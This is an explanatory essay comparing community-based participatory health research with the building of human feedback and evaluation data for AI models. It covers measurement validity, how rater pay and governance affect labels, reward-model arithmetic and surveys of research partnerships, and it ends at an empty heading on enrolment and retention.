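# Lessons from community-based participatory research for building human feedback and evaluation data

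## Participatory health research, human feedback data and validity

Community-based participatory research (CBPR) is an approach to health research in which members of the community under study share decisions, money and credit with academic researchers. It took its present form in US public health in the 1990s, largely in work with poor neighbourhoods, tribal nations and other groups that had reason to distrust researchers. Human feedback data are the ratings, rankings, test questions and scoring criteria that people produce so that developers can train and test AI models. The two fields rarely meet, but in both, someone asks people for a report or a judgement and treats the answer as a measure of something larger, such as the rate of depression in a district or the helpfulness of a chatbot. What the answer measures may depend on who writes the question, who pays for the answer and who can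 object to either.

### Origins

*Community-Based Participatory Research for Health* (Wallerstein, Duran and colleagues, 2018) traces most participatory approaches to one of two traditions. The German social psychologist Kurt Lewin coined the term "action research" in the 1940s for a cycle of planning, acting and investigating the results. His successors used it mainly to solve practical problems inside organisations, with practitioners working alongside academics. The Brazilian educator Paulo Freire had a more political aim. He held that the facts of people's lives include how those people perceive them, so researchers who treat a community purely as an object of study will miss some of the facts. Community-based participatory research (CBPR) took the words "community-based" from American public health practice and most of its values from Freire's tradition.

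In a 1998 review, Barbara Israel and three colleagues at the University of Michigan set out eight principles of community-based research that became the standard statement. UC ANR's *Introduction to Community-Based Research* summarises and reprints the review. The principles are that researchers should treat the community as a unit of identity, build on its strengths, share control over every phase of the work, tie knowledge to action, learn from their partners as well as teach them, work in repeated cycles, take a broad view of health, and return the findings to everyone involved in plain language. Israel and her colleagues presented these as goals that projects reach to varying degrees. They also distinguished research *in* a community, where the place is only a setting, from research *with* a community, whose members influence all aspects of the study. They collected 13 reasons for working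 this way, one of which is that local knowledge improves the quality and validity of research. They took that reason from earlier writers and did not test it in the review.

### Consulting, recruiting and sharing control

Researchers can consult people, or recruit thousands of them, and still make every decision themselves. Wallerstein (2020), in *Commentary on Community-Based Participatory Research and Community Engaged Research in Health*, gives the example of focus groups, which look participatory and can help residents identify research questions, but change little if academics still make all the research decisions. She looks for a standing body, such as a community advisory board or a joint research team, that takes part in every stage from choosing the question to using the results. Community members may not be able to run statistical software, but they can write survey questions and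 help decide which analyses to do and what the results mean.

US federal guidance covers a wide range of community engagement. According to *Harnessing the Power of Community Engagement for Population Health* (2025), the 2011 edition of the federal *Principles of Community Engagement* described a continuum from outreach, in which academics simply educate the public, to shared leadership. CBPR belongs at the shared-leadership end.

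The Tuskegee study is an extreme case of local involvement without local control. For four decades the US Public Health Service observed Black men with untreated syphilis, and it kept withholding treatment long after penicillin became available. It enlisted Black church leaders, community elders and plantation owners to encourage the men to take part. This was very effective for recruitment, but it gave the men no say in what the researchers did to them.

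Projects that call themselves participatory often share less power than the definition requires. Wallerstein and colleagues cite a 2012 review in which 42 percent of studies involved community members in selecting the research question, and only 8 percent involved them in writing the proposal or gave them financial responsibilities. The label alone is therefore weak evidence of who decided what, so it helps to examine governance, compensation and power-sharing separately.

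Governance means the formal rules on who approves a project, controls its budget and decides how its data are used. For example, some American projects need final approval from a tribal government or health board. Oetzel, Wallerstein and colleagues (2018) recorded this requirement in *Impact of Participatory Health Research*, which tested a model of how partnerships work.

Compensation includes what people receive and the rule for when they receive it. ARC East of England, a British research collaboration, usually pays members of the public £27.50 an hour for a meeting that needs little or no preparation. Across the wider system that funds it, payments range from £13.80 to £495 depending on the nature and level of the involvement, according to UCLH BRC's *NIHR increases payment rates for public involvement in research*. The amount depends on the task, and people aren't paid more for giving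 the answers researchers hoped for.

Power-sharing is the degree to which people outside the research team can change decisions, whatever the formal rules. The board of a Detroit partnership between community organisations, health agencies and the University of Michigan uses a "70 percent rule", under which a decision goes through only if every partner is at least 70 percent in favour. A community organisation with weaker support for a decision can therefore block it even if the university is in favour. It may never do so, though, because differences of income, education and race affect who attends meetings and whose opinion counts, according to a 1998 review reprinted by UC ANR.

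### From a person's judgement to a model's score

Collecting human feedback data begins with instructions, in which a developer decides what people should judge and how much freedom they have in judging it. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) distinguishes prescriptive collection, in which annotators assess outputs against a narrow set of principles, from descriptive collection, which leaves more room for their own views.

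The developer or a contractor then recruits people, deciding which backgrounds and expertise to look for, which crowdwork platform to use and how to pay. Annotators, also called raters, label data and compare model outputs. Red-teamers try to make a model behave badly so that developers can record and fix the failures. Domain experts, such as physicians, write or grade test questions in their own field.

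These people then produce the raw judgements. An annotator typically reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and a set of these choices is called preference data. A red-teamer submits the prompts that caused problems. A physician might write a question together with a rubric, which is a list of criteria for scoring the answers. The developer checks the quality of this work and needs a policy for disagreements, such as taking the majority view or discarding disputed items.

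For training, preference data usually go into a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a number. In the common formulation, if answers A and B have the numbers $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If one answer leads by one point, its chance is about 73 percent. Developers fit the reward model so that these probabilities match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible, then train the main model to produce answers that get high scores. Truth and usefulness affect the scores only through the raters' choices, so if raters tend to prefer confident answers, the reward model will tend to score confident answers higher.

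For testing, the judgements go into a benchmark score instead, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly or the share of rubric criteria it meets. Developers, customers and regulators may use that score to choose between models or to decide whether one is fit for release, but they seldom see the individual judgements behind it.

Models now do part of the rating. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model compares outputs in place of a human annotator; in testing, a model called a "judge" scores answers against a rubric. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* that the scores can be no better than the judge. A judge trained mostly on Western pictures may score pictures of non-Western clothing or food badly. People still have to choose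 the criteria, and in that study members of three communities helped to write the rubrics.

### What makes a score valid

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score or label as a measure of the thing its makers say it measures. The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published an influential framework for judging it in 2001, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted that framework to generative AI. It has three stages:

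1. Define the concept. Researchers start with a loose idea that has many meanings and narrow it to an explicit definition, tied to things they can observe. (The technical term is systematization.)
2. Turn the definition into an instrument, for example a set of annotation guidelines plus a rule for combining the answers (operationalization).
3. Apply the instrument to a set of cases and obtain the measurements.

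Wallach and colleagues add a process of interrogation, in which people question the definition, the instrument and the results before anyone relies on them.

Their running example is text that demeans social groups. A team defines it by choosing which groups to consider and listing the linguistic patterns that count, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The team then builds the instrument by writing guidelines with examples and counterexamples and choosing who will count the patterns. Sociolinguists are good at spotting them, members of the groups have experience of being demeaned, and crowdworkers probably cost the least but may need more training. Finally, the team applies the instrument to a sample of model outputs and adds up the counts.

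AI developers often build a test or labelling task without first defining precisely what it should measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, give only high-level definitions of a stereotype. Crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a factually true generalisation about a group counts. Two workers could give opposite labels without either making a mistake, and the final score would mix their definitions in unknown proportions. The same can happen when a developer asks people to choose "the more helpful answer" without defining "helpful".

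Separating the stages also shows where outsiders can contribute. People who aren't engineers can argue about what should count as demeaning, but they will find it hard to challenge a finished scoring system. Johnson and colleagues observe that developers typically bring participants in only at the end, to rate outputs. For Adcock and Collier, validity concerned whether scores capture the researcher's chosen definition, and disputes about the definition itself were a separate matter. Wallach and colleagues open the definition to question too. Their broader view fits participatory research better, because a community may well object to how researchers framed the problem before any scores are collected.

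Reliability is different from validity, though people often confuse the two. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when somebody repeats it. The textbook chapter *Scale reliability and validity* gives the example of a bathroom scale that always reads ten pounds too low, which makes it perfectly reliable but wrong. Suppose that two raters each mark 100 medical answers as acceptable or not, and that 30 of the answers contain a dangerous error. If both raters judge by how fluent the writing is, they might agree on 95 of the 100 answers, which would look excellent in a report on data quality, and still both accept 25 of the 30 dangerous ones.

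Hiring more raters does not remove a bias that they all share. If each rating is the sum of the true value, the shared bias and the rater's own random error, then averaging over many raters shrinks the random error towards zero but leaves the shared bias unchanged.

One threat to validity is poor content coverage, which means that an instrument leaves out important parts of the concept it is meant to measure. Wallach and colleagues imagine disabled people reading the list of demeaning patterns and pointing out that it omits calling them "inspirational". An annotator who follows the guidelines will never record that pattern, however carefully they work.

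Response bias is a systematic gap between what people report and what is true or what they think. A partner in a cancer-screening project in San Francisco's Chinatown told Oetzel and colleagues that recent immigrants were sceptical of research and might suspect the government of trying to get something from them. Such suspicion is a reason to answer less candidly, although the interview does not show how many people did. Raters can also have reasons to answer less candidly, such as wanting to keep their jobs.

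Measurement invariance holds when a question or criterion means the same thing to different groups. If one group of annotators takes "offensive" to mean rude and another takes it to mean threatening, a gap between their average ratings is weak evidence about the outputs they rated. Pooling the ratings is also risky, because the result depends on how many annotators the developer happened to recruit from each group.

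The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that the consequences of using a score should be fundamental to validity. For example, a filter built on scores for demeaning text might suppress a model's advice to members of the groups it was meant to protect when they ask for help writing about their own lives. A bad consequence can show that the definition behind a score was too crude for its intended use. It does not prove that the score was inaccurate, so it makes sense to examine accuracy and consequences separately.

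Wallach and colleagues mention unfair pay for annotators under this last heading, as a threat to the annotators' well-being. For feedback data, the main question is whether pay, governance and power-sharing also change the labels themselves, and if so, whether the labels become more or less valid. The evidence from health research includes surveys of partnerships, experiments on who asks the questions, studies that checked whether participants answered truthfully, and case histories of patients and tribes who gained or lacked control. The evidence from AI includes experiments on raters, field studies of annotators and red-teamers at work, evaluations that communities helped to build, and audits of tests that domain experts wrote. Much of this evidence is indirect. Few of the health studies tested validity itself, and some of the strongest results come from ordinary surveys and trials that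 were not designed to be participatory.

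## Theory: how control, pay and power could change a measurement

Sharing decisions with people or paying them differently can affect a label only by changing a step between the concept being measured and the score. The four likely steps are how the concept is defined, who takes part, what they are willing to say, and how others interpret their answers.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two threats to validity. A test may cover too little of what it is meant to measure, or its scores may depend on something irrelevant, as when a test of subject knowledge is so wordy that poor readers do badly. He thought every assessment suffers from both to some degree.

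### Who defines the concept

Balazs and Morello-Frosch (2013), in *The Three Rs*, argue that community participation improves the rigour, relevance and reach of science. They use "rigour" to mean good design, data collection and interpretation, "relevance" to mean whether a study asks the right question, and "reach" to mean how widely the findings spread and whether people can use them. Rigour and relevance directly affect validity, while reach matters mainly for what happens to a result later.

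One of their two cases is a study of air and dust in 40 homes next to the Chevron oil refinery in Richmond, California, and 10 homes in Bolinas, a rural community. Communities for a Better Environment, a regional environmental justice organisation, was a partner. Together with the study's advisory council, it pressed the researchers to sample a place without heavy industry or traffic, so they included Bolinas. It also asked them to test for pollutants that come mainly from burning oil, so they added vanadium, nickel and sulfates to their original list of chemicals. These additions let the study show that chemicals from heavy oil combustion were getting into Richmond homes.

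In the other case, researchers planned to study drinking water in one county of California's San Joaquin Valley, but the sample was too small for a robust analysis. Their local partner, the Community Water Center, proposed covering the whole valley, which gave the study more water systems and a wider range of water quality.

These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show how large the effect is. An experienced exposure scientist might have asked for a comparison site anyway. Balazs and Morello-Frosch worked on the projects they describe and chose two successful ones. They also call for more systematic evaluation.

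Partners can also help define what will be measured before any instrument exists. In *A community-partnered process for construct & measure development*, university and community members spent three years on an adult "mindset" that combines reading, racial equity and relationships with children. They agreed on a definition, then built a scale to measure it.

An annotator who compares two chatbot answers has much less influence. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues point out in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) that ranking fixed alternatives works only if people's preferences fall within the options offered. Suppose both answers to a question about chest pain fail to tell the reader to call an ambulance. The annotator can pick the less bad answer, but her choice doesn't record that both omitted this advice.

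### Who joins and who stays

Control over recruitment matters because averaging over more raters leaves their shared bias unchanged. If that bias is $b$, and each rater's independent random error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ ratings has a mean squared error (the expected squared distance from the truth) of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $b = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 1$, the error is 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19 for 10 raters and 0.09 + 0.001 = 0.091 for 1,000. The developer pays for a hundred times as many ratings but only about halves the error. A pool of 100 raters with a shared bias of 0.1 would have a much lower error of 0.02.

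Statisticians sometimes express this as an effective sample size, which *Missing data as data* defines as the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate. In the example, the 1,000 biased raters give an estimate about as accurate as 11 unbiased raters would.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records from May to September 2021. The larger survey had a median sample of 25,000 but did not use probability sampling, and it overestimated uptake by 37 percentage points on average. The smaller survey, which did use probability sampling, had a median sample of 2,700 and a smaller but still large error of 14 points.

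The shared bias of a pool is the average of its members' biases, so changing the mix of people can lower it. If one group rates harm 0.3 too low and another rates it 0.3 too high, their biases would cancel out in a pool with equal numbers of each. But nobody can confirm this without an independent idea of the right answer, and for a contested concept there may not be one.

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of whoever visits its website and chooses between two anonymous answers. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) found that 76.3 percent of prompts in a sample of its conversations were in English, compared with English's estimated 25.9 percent share among internet users. This makes it risky to treat the rankings as the preferences of people in general, although it does not prove the rankings wrong, because the language of a prompt does not reveal how the user voted.

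Developers also choose which raters to keep. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI selected annotators who agreed with each other when it trained GPT-3, and another team used a "super group" who agreed closely with experts. This removes careless raters, but it may also remove careful ones with a minority view. Suppose that screening a pool of 10 raters halves $\sigma$ to 0.5 but raises $b$ from 0.3 to 0.45. The error rises from 0.19 to about 0.23, even though the ratings look more consistent. Screening for consistency can also favor certain views. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the more consistent annotators also judged harm more strictly.

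Pay can have a similar effect without any deliberate screening. At 10 cents an item, a rater who spends 30 seconds on each earns $12 an hour, while one who takes two minutes to check the facts earns $3 and will probably leave first.

### What people say when an answer affects their pay or standing

People who have joined may still not say what they think. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, note that raters may fear retaliation, want to be nice or have a conflict of interest. Patients rarely earn a bonus for a particular answer, but they may depend on the clinic that is asking, and who interviews them can also affect their answers. For annotators, the pay rule itself can be a reason to give an answer they don't believe.

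A hypothetical rater earns 10 cents an item, plus 5 cents if her label matches the majority. She has spotted an error in a convincing answer and thinks there is an 80 percent chance the majority will disagree with her. The truthful label earns her 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 11 cents on average, and the other label earns her 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 cents. Over 200 such items, she would earn $6 less by labeling truthfully.

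A larger panel strengthens the incentive to conform. Suppose 80 percent of raters would disagree with her. If the developer compares her label with that of one other rater, drawn at random, answering honestly costs her an average of 3 cents an item. If the developer uses the majority label of three others, that majority will disagree with her about 90 percent of the time, and answering honestly costs her about 4 cents on average. With a very large panel, she is almost certain to lose the bonus if she answers honestly, so the average cost is nearly the full 5 cents.

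On easy items, the same rule is harmless or even useful. A rater who expects 80 percent of the others to agree with her earns the most by answering truthfully, and she has a reason to pay attention. The rule does harm on items where a few raters have noticed something the rest missed, and those may be the most important items in safety testing.

The effect carries over into training. Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer answer A and 20 prefer answer B. A reward model fitted to those choices would score A about 1.4 points higher than B. If 15 of the 20 dissenters choose A to collect the bonus, A's lead grows to about 2.9 points, although nobody has changed their mind. Measured agreement also rises from 80 to 95 percent, which the developer may well interpret as better data.

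Miller and colleagues show that a rater may have reason to lie even when she has no unusual opinion. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product satisfies 85 percent of its users, and a bad one satisfies 45 percent. A user who has a bad experience should conclude that the product is probably bad, but the next user still has a 54 percent chance of being satisfied. If her pay depends on matching the next report, she should call the product good.

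Their remedy is to pay her for how well her report predicts the next one. The payer uses her report to work out the probability of each possible next report, and gives her a higher score if the one that arrives had a high probability. If she honestly reports a bad experience, the payer calculates a 54 percent probability that the next report will come from a satisfied user. If she lies, the payer calculates 71 percent, which is too high. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, her expected score is −0.69 for honesty and −0.75 for lying, so she can expect to earn more by being honest. The payer can add a constant so that no payment is negative.

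This method, called peer prediction, requires the payer to know how common good products and good experiences are, and to model groups of raters separately if their tastes differ. Honesty is also a rater's best choice only if they expect the others to be honest. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models and relaxes one requirement. Honesty remains approximately the best policy even if participants start with different beliefs, provided that the pool is large and its beliefs are representative.

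Flat pay is much simpler, though people may put in less effort. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models this trade-off for employees. A worker whose supervisor judges the work subjectively has a reason to repeat the supervisor's opinion, so a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep its workers honest. An annotator who loses access to work after disagreeing with a reviewer has much the same incentive to agree, even if the pay per item is flat.

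### Who interprets disagreement and decides on use

Even honest raters disagree, and somebody has to decide whether a disagreement is noise or information. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader concept that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a standard. A developer faces a similar choice when some raters mark down a correct answer because it is condescending. Their ratings contain an error if "helpful" just means correct, but if it includes treating the reader with respect, discarding those ratings removes part of the concept. Statistics can't determine which definition is right, so it matters who has the authority to choose.

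Messick made consequences part of validity, but he held that a bad consequence counts against a test's validity only if it happened because the test missed something it should measure or picked up something irrelevant. Otherwise it is a problem of social policy. Suppose a hospital rejects a medical chatbot because of its low test score. The developer's lost sale is not evidence against the test if the chatbot scored low for giving dangerous advice, but it is if graders marked the chatbot down for using British drug names.

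The people affected by a decision may be the first to notice such a fault, which is a practical reason to give them a say in how others use the scores. They would need that say more than once, because, as Wallach and colleagues argue, a measure found valid in one context needs checking again before anyone uses it in another. A community group might help write a rubric for harmless small talk and later find that a developer is using it to approve a counselling product. Without some control over how the rubric is used, the group could object but could not stop the developer.

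### Arguments that participation harms validity

Partners may want a particular result, and could steer a study towards the places and pollutants most likely to support it. In Richmond, Communities for a Better Environment used the exposure data to oppose a permit for expanding the refinery. In the San Joaquin Valley, the Community Water Center already suspected that Latino and low-income residents had the worst water, and a United Nations official cited the preliminary findings well before the peer-reviewed ones appeared. Balazs and Morello-Frosch count the early citation as a success for reach, but it would have been awkward if the findings had not held up.

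Good design limits what any interested party can do. Academics, companies and funders have stakes too, and an AI developer certainly has one in its own model's score, but that doesn't make the partner's stake harmless. In the refinery study, the comparison site in Bolinas could have weakened the case against Chevron. The researchers found some of the world's highest household levels of brominated flame retardants both there and near the refinery, which points to furniture foam rather than to Chevron. In the water study, community members helped to define the variables but did not collect or analyse the data. For ordinary reviewing, Miller and colleagues suggest random selection of reviewers, anonymous reports and recusal.

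Community leaders also may not speak for members. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how British administrators in tropical Africa in the 1920s governed through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from this apparent participation. Modern projects have milder versions of the problem. Delgado and colleagues found that participatory AI projects often use human or algorithmic proxies in place of the people concerned. In the error formula, ten community leaders who share an outlook are ten raters with the same $b$.

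It may help to separate the two jobs, so that an organisation negotiates over money and data use while a random sample of members supplies the ratings. Some traditions of democratic deliberation already choose participants at random to reflect the range of views in a population. Random selection won't always work, since a small or stigmatised group may have no list of members to draw from, and a person chosen at random may know little about the issue.

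Closeness may also make people disclose less. A woman might tell a stranger about her drug use but hide it from an interviewer who goes to her church. The wish to be nice and the fear of retaliation are likely to be stronger among people who will meet again. But someone who distrusts outsiders may be franker with a neighbour. Theory alone doesn't show which effect is larger, and it probably varies with the topic. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by having partners write the questions and letting participants answer privately.

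The most serious objection is that participation may only legitimise decisions already made. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined 22 documents about a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, a police surveillance programme in Detroit, and Oakland's rules on police surveillance technology. They argue that agencies record the input that fits their forms, such as attendance counts and coded comments, and lose the input that would constrain them most, such as a demand not to deploy the system. They call this the "legibility trap". For measurement, it means the data are systematically incomplete. For example, a consultation report could list forty suggested improvements but omit that half the participants wanted the project stopped.

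Weak participation is common in both AI and health research. In most of the 80 participatory AI papers that Delgado and colleagues analysed, researchers consulted people on narrow details instead of letting them make key decisions. In health research, a 2023 review of randomised trials in marginalised populations, summarised in *The Role of Power in Co-Approaches to Health Research*, found that community members rarely helped collect or analyse the data.

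Defenders of participation can reply that this is an objection to participation without power, and therefore a reason to share more power. Pandey and Saxena treat Oakland as a partial exception, because a city ordinance gave the public a legal role in decisions about buying surveillance technology. But an exemption for "exigent circumstances" meant the authorities could bypass the process, as the organisers saw immediately. Three contrasting cases also can't show how often the trap occurs, and official documents record what agencies wrote down but are weaker evidence of what changed their minds. Delgado and colleagues note that some people favour participation simply because it is right to include those whom a decision affects. That may be a sufficient reason to do it, but it doesn't show whether the labels become more accurate.

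### Where the analogy is weak

Patients in health research mostly report on their own lives. Nobody knows better than the patient how much her knee hurts, so if she understands the question, remembers correctly and answers candidly, her report is close to the best evidence available. An annotator judging whether a chatbot has explained a tax rule correctly has no such advantage. She can answer honestly and still be wrong because she doesn't know enough about tax law, and a fairer contract wouldn't change that.

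The analogy holds better for labelling tasks that ask for reactions than for those that ask for factual judgements. Someone who says which of two answers she prefers, or whether a joke demeans people like her, is reporting her own reactions, much as a patient does. Messick's principles apply to both kinds of task, because he meant "score" to cover judgements of objects, including the quality of artistic products, as well as measurements of people. But the remedies differ, because candour matters most for reactions, while expertise matters at least as much as candour for factual judgements.

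Domain experts who write reference answers are even further from a patient's position. Their answers become the standard, so an expert's mistake counts against every model that gets the question right. SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of factual recall, has 4,326 questions, each with one supposedly indisputable answer. Zahra and colleagues traced 117 of them, or 2.7 percent, to one contributor who kept asking when Colombian municipalities were founded. If that person had relied on a faulty source, the errors would have entered the answer key together, with no second opinion to average them out.

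The community is also harder to identify in annotation work. Residents of Richmond share a history and live near the same refinery, and the findings concern them. More than 49,000 crowdworkers in 167 countries worked on the image dataset ImageNet, and they may have had little in common besides the platform that paid them. Annotators are often not the people the model will affect. A worker in Nairobi may rate answers for users in Ohio. Giving her a voice in the pay rule could make her labels more honest, but it would not give those users a say in what counts as a good answer.

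## Surveys of research partnerships

Two national surveys of American health research partnerships have examined whether partnerships that share control also involve community members more deeply. Both tested versions of the CBPR conceptual model, an account of how partnerships are supposed to work. Its developers drew on earlier research, a survey of practitioners and a national board of academic and community experts. In the model, contextual factors such as local history and the partners' skills and resources shape the partnership, including who makes decisions and whether partners trust each other. The partnership then shapes the research, including which tasks community members take on, and the research leads to outcomes, from new skills to better health. Much the same group of researchers developed the model, adapted the survey scales and ran both tests.

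### Who answered

For the first survey, Research for Improved Health, Oetzel and colleagues identified 294 CBPR projects that had federal funding in 2009. In 2011, 200 of the project leaders answered a questionnaire about facts such as who had approved the project and how the partners divided the budget. These leaders could name three community partners and one academic colleague to answer a second questionnaire about how the partnership worked and what it had achieved. In all, 450 people answered it. The statistical model covers 161 projects, or 55 percent of the 294.

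The second survey, Engage for Equity, ran from 2016 to 2018. *Exploring theoretical mechanisms of community-engaged research* (Oetzel, Boursaw and colleagues, 2022) started with 413 projects and analysed answers from 453 people in 165 (40 percent) of them. Project leaders again chose which partners to nominate. Academics outnumbered community partners by 266 to 186.

### What the statistical models found

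Both teams used structural equation modelling, which fits several regression equations at once and can include qualities that nobody can observe directly. For example, the researchers inferred "relationships" from scores for leadership, dialogue, conflict resolution and trust, assuming that these rise and fall together because they share a cause. The researcher draws arrows between the qualities, and the software estimates a number for each arrow, called a path. A path of 0.5 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on the first quality tend to score half a standard deviation higher on the second, if the other qualities with arrows to the second are equal.

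These are the paths from the 2022 analysis:

| From | To | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership's capacity | Commitment to collective empowerment | 0.72 |
| Commitment to collective empowerment | Relationships | 0.84 |
| Commitment to collective empowerment | Synergy (working well together) | 0.63 |
| Relationships | Synergy | 0.28 |
| Commitment to collective empowerment | Community engagement in research tasks | 0.61 |
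| Structural governance | Community engagement in research tasks | 0.19 |
| Synergy | Benefits to partners and partnership | 0.55 |
| Community engagement in research tasks | Benefits to partners and partnership | 0.40 |
| Benefits to partners and partnership | Projected long-term outcomes | 0.88 |

"Structural governance" combines who approves the project for the community, whether partners decide jointly about resources, and whether they share the budget. Its path to engagement is positive but small. Multiplying the path coefficients gives a total association with long-term outcomes of 0.19 × 0.40 × 0.88, or about 0.07 of a standard deviation.

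Commitment to collective empowerment has much larger path coefficients than governance, but part of the difference probably comes from how the team measured them. The same people rated their commitment, relationships, synergy and outcomes, and someone who feels good about a project may rate everything highly. The governance data came from a separate, more factual questionnaire that leaders filled out, so this tendency should inflate its path less. The gap between 0.61 and 0.19 is therefore weak evidence that formal rules matter less than shared commitment.

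The name "empowerment" also overstates what the scale measures. Of its four parts, partners' influence is the closest to power-sharing, but it had the weakest connection with the overall score, at 0.47, compared with 0.95 for agreement that the project followed partnership principles. In the 2018 analysis, Oetzel and colleagues dropped their scales for influence and for changes in power relations because these overlapped too much with other scales. Neither model therefore isolates the effect of being able to change a decision.

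The 2018 data measure formal approval and money separately. About a quarter of the projects had final approval from a tribal government or health board, and on average 36 percent of a project's resources went to the community. Approval correlated with the community's share of resources (0.24), and that share correlated with engagement in research tasks (0.22). But the correlation between approval and engagement was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. If approval increased engagement only by bringing in more money, the expected correlation would be about 0.24 × 0.22, or 0.05, which a survey this small could easily fail to detect.

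Shared control over hiring, money and in-kind resources had a stronger correlation with engagement, at 0.41. So who controls the budget looks like a better indicator of whether community members help do the research than who signed the approval. Approval can still matter, since a tribe might use its veto only once, but in a very important dispute. Case histories are more likely to show this than an average over 161 projects.

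### A weak result about relationships

The 2022 paper has a second analysis, and I-catching as its main result is, it rests on very little.

Oetzel and colleagues report that high community engagement in research was most consistent with strong governance combined with weak relationships. Taken literally, this would mean that partners do more of the research when their relationships are weak.

The method, fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, scores each project from 0 to 1 on how fully it has a feature, then scores combinations of features. Four combinations paired strong governance with weak relationships, and only one of the 165 projects fitted any of them.

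Their high consistency largely results from how the scores are calculated. A combination scores no higher than its lowest part, and the score for weak relationships is 1 minus the score for relationships. Relationships averaged 0.85, so a typical project could score at most about 0.15 on any combination that includes weak relationships. A combination counts as consistent with engagement when its score is no higher than the engagement score, which averaged 0.48, so almost any combination that includes weak relationships will meet this condition. All eight of them had a consistency above 0.9, whether governance was strong or weak.

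Of the two most common combinations, the one with strong governance, capacity, empowerment and relationships (59 projects) had a consistency of 0.86, and the one with all of these except strong governance (81 projects) had a consistency of 0.69. This difference fits the positive path from governance to engagement, but it comes from the same answers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Why better partnerships may not mean better measurement

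Some tasks in the engagement scales, such as designing survey questions or interpreting findings, could affect validity. But neither team checked whether the questions that community partners helped write produced more accurate answers. Checking this would require comparing answers collected in different ways, as in trials that use patients as interviewers.

The surveys also measure outcomes through the partners' opinions. For one item in the 2018 study, partners rated how much the project had improved, or would improve, the health of the community. Most projects in Engage for Equity had at least two years of funding left when the researchers selected them, so many answers about long-term outcomes must have been forecasts. Partners may well judge their own projects correctly, but they also have reasons to be hopeful.

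Partners in the first survey tended to agree with each other about outcomes, which suggests their reports are reliable but doesn't rule out a shared bias. Partners may agree less about how much the community participated. In *On Measuring Community Participation in Research*, Khodyakov, Stockdale and colleagues (2012) found that academic and community partners perceived it differently. A three-way label of no participation, consultation or engagement was unreliable, so they proposed a 12-item index of specific research tasks. Both national surveys built on that index.

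Each survey also measured these qualities at roughly one point in time, which makes it hard to tell which ones influence the others. Giving community members more of the budget may lead them to do more of the research, but a project that already relies on them for interviewing will need to pay them more. A structural equation model can fit the data well even if it reverses some causes and effects.

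Partial response is a further problem, and the direction of the bias is hard to know. Leaders of failing partnerships may be less likely to reply, and those who do reply may nominate colleagues they get on with. Both would make partnerships look better on average. But losing the worst partnerships also narrows the range of scores, which could make real links look weaker than they are.

Many other partnership measures have been tested less than these. A 2012 review by Sandoval and colleagues found that many scales in use lacked basic evidence of reliability or validity. More recently, *A short pragmatic tool for evaluating community engagement* (2025) describes how 13 academic and 8 community experts helped cut a 93-item questionnaire to 30 items. A shorter questionnaire should help more projects track their partnerships, but it still measures the partnership rather than the accuracy of the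 data.

### Reviews of research quality

Viswanathan, Ammerman and colleagues (2004) came closer to addressing data quality in *Community-Based Participatory Research*. They reviewed 60 North American studies for a federal health agency. They gave the 12 studies that had completed and evaluated an intervention separate scores, from 1 to 3, for research quality and community participation.

Research quality depended heavily on study design. The randomised trials averaged 2.7, while the one study with no experimental element scored 1.5. Participation scores varied much less, at 2.3 and 1.95 respectively. The reviewers found little evidence that strong collaboration went with weak research, which counts against the worry that sharing control must reduce rigour. However, twelve studies are too few to rule out a moderate reduction.

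The reviewers found that eight of the 12 studies reported better recruitment through participation, but only three reported better measures. One mentioned possible recruitment bias, and another found that the participatory work took staff away from delivering the intervention. These are mostly researchers' accounts of their own projects, and researchers who have spent years building a partnership may be reluctant to publish its drawbacks. The reviewers could not tell whether the reported benefits led to better results than other approaches would have.

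Jagosh, Macaulay and colleagues (2012), in *Uncovering the benefits of participatory research*, used a different method, realist review, which examines how a programme works and in what circumstances. They traced 23 partnerships through 276 publications and concluded that partners could achieve more together than separately, though the review also found some negative outcomes. Ortiz, Nash and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Partnerships, Processes, and Outcomes* that the literature was too varied for the realist review to establish consistent links between context, ways of partnering and outcomes.

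Ortiz and colleagues examined 100 reviews published from 2005 to 2018 and found only one meta-analysis of what makes partnering succeed. One of the 100 reviews, covering 20 participatory studies of mental health among ethnic minorities, criticised the continued reliance on traditional assessment tools and clinical instruments. This matters for validity because a community can have real influence over how a study is run without having any say in what counts as depression.

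*Mapping key issues and useful theory* (2025) lists aspects of participatory health research that still need development, including working rigorously with knowledge from experience and compatibility with biomedical research.

### Enrolment and retention

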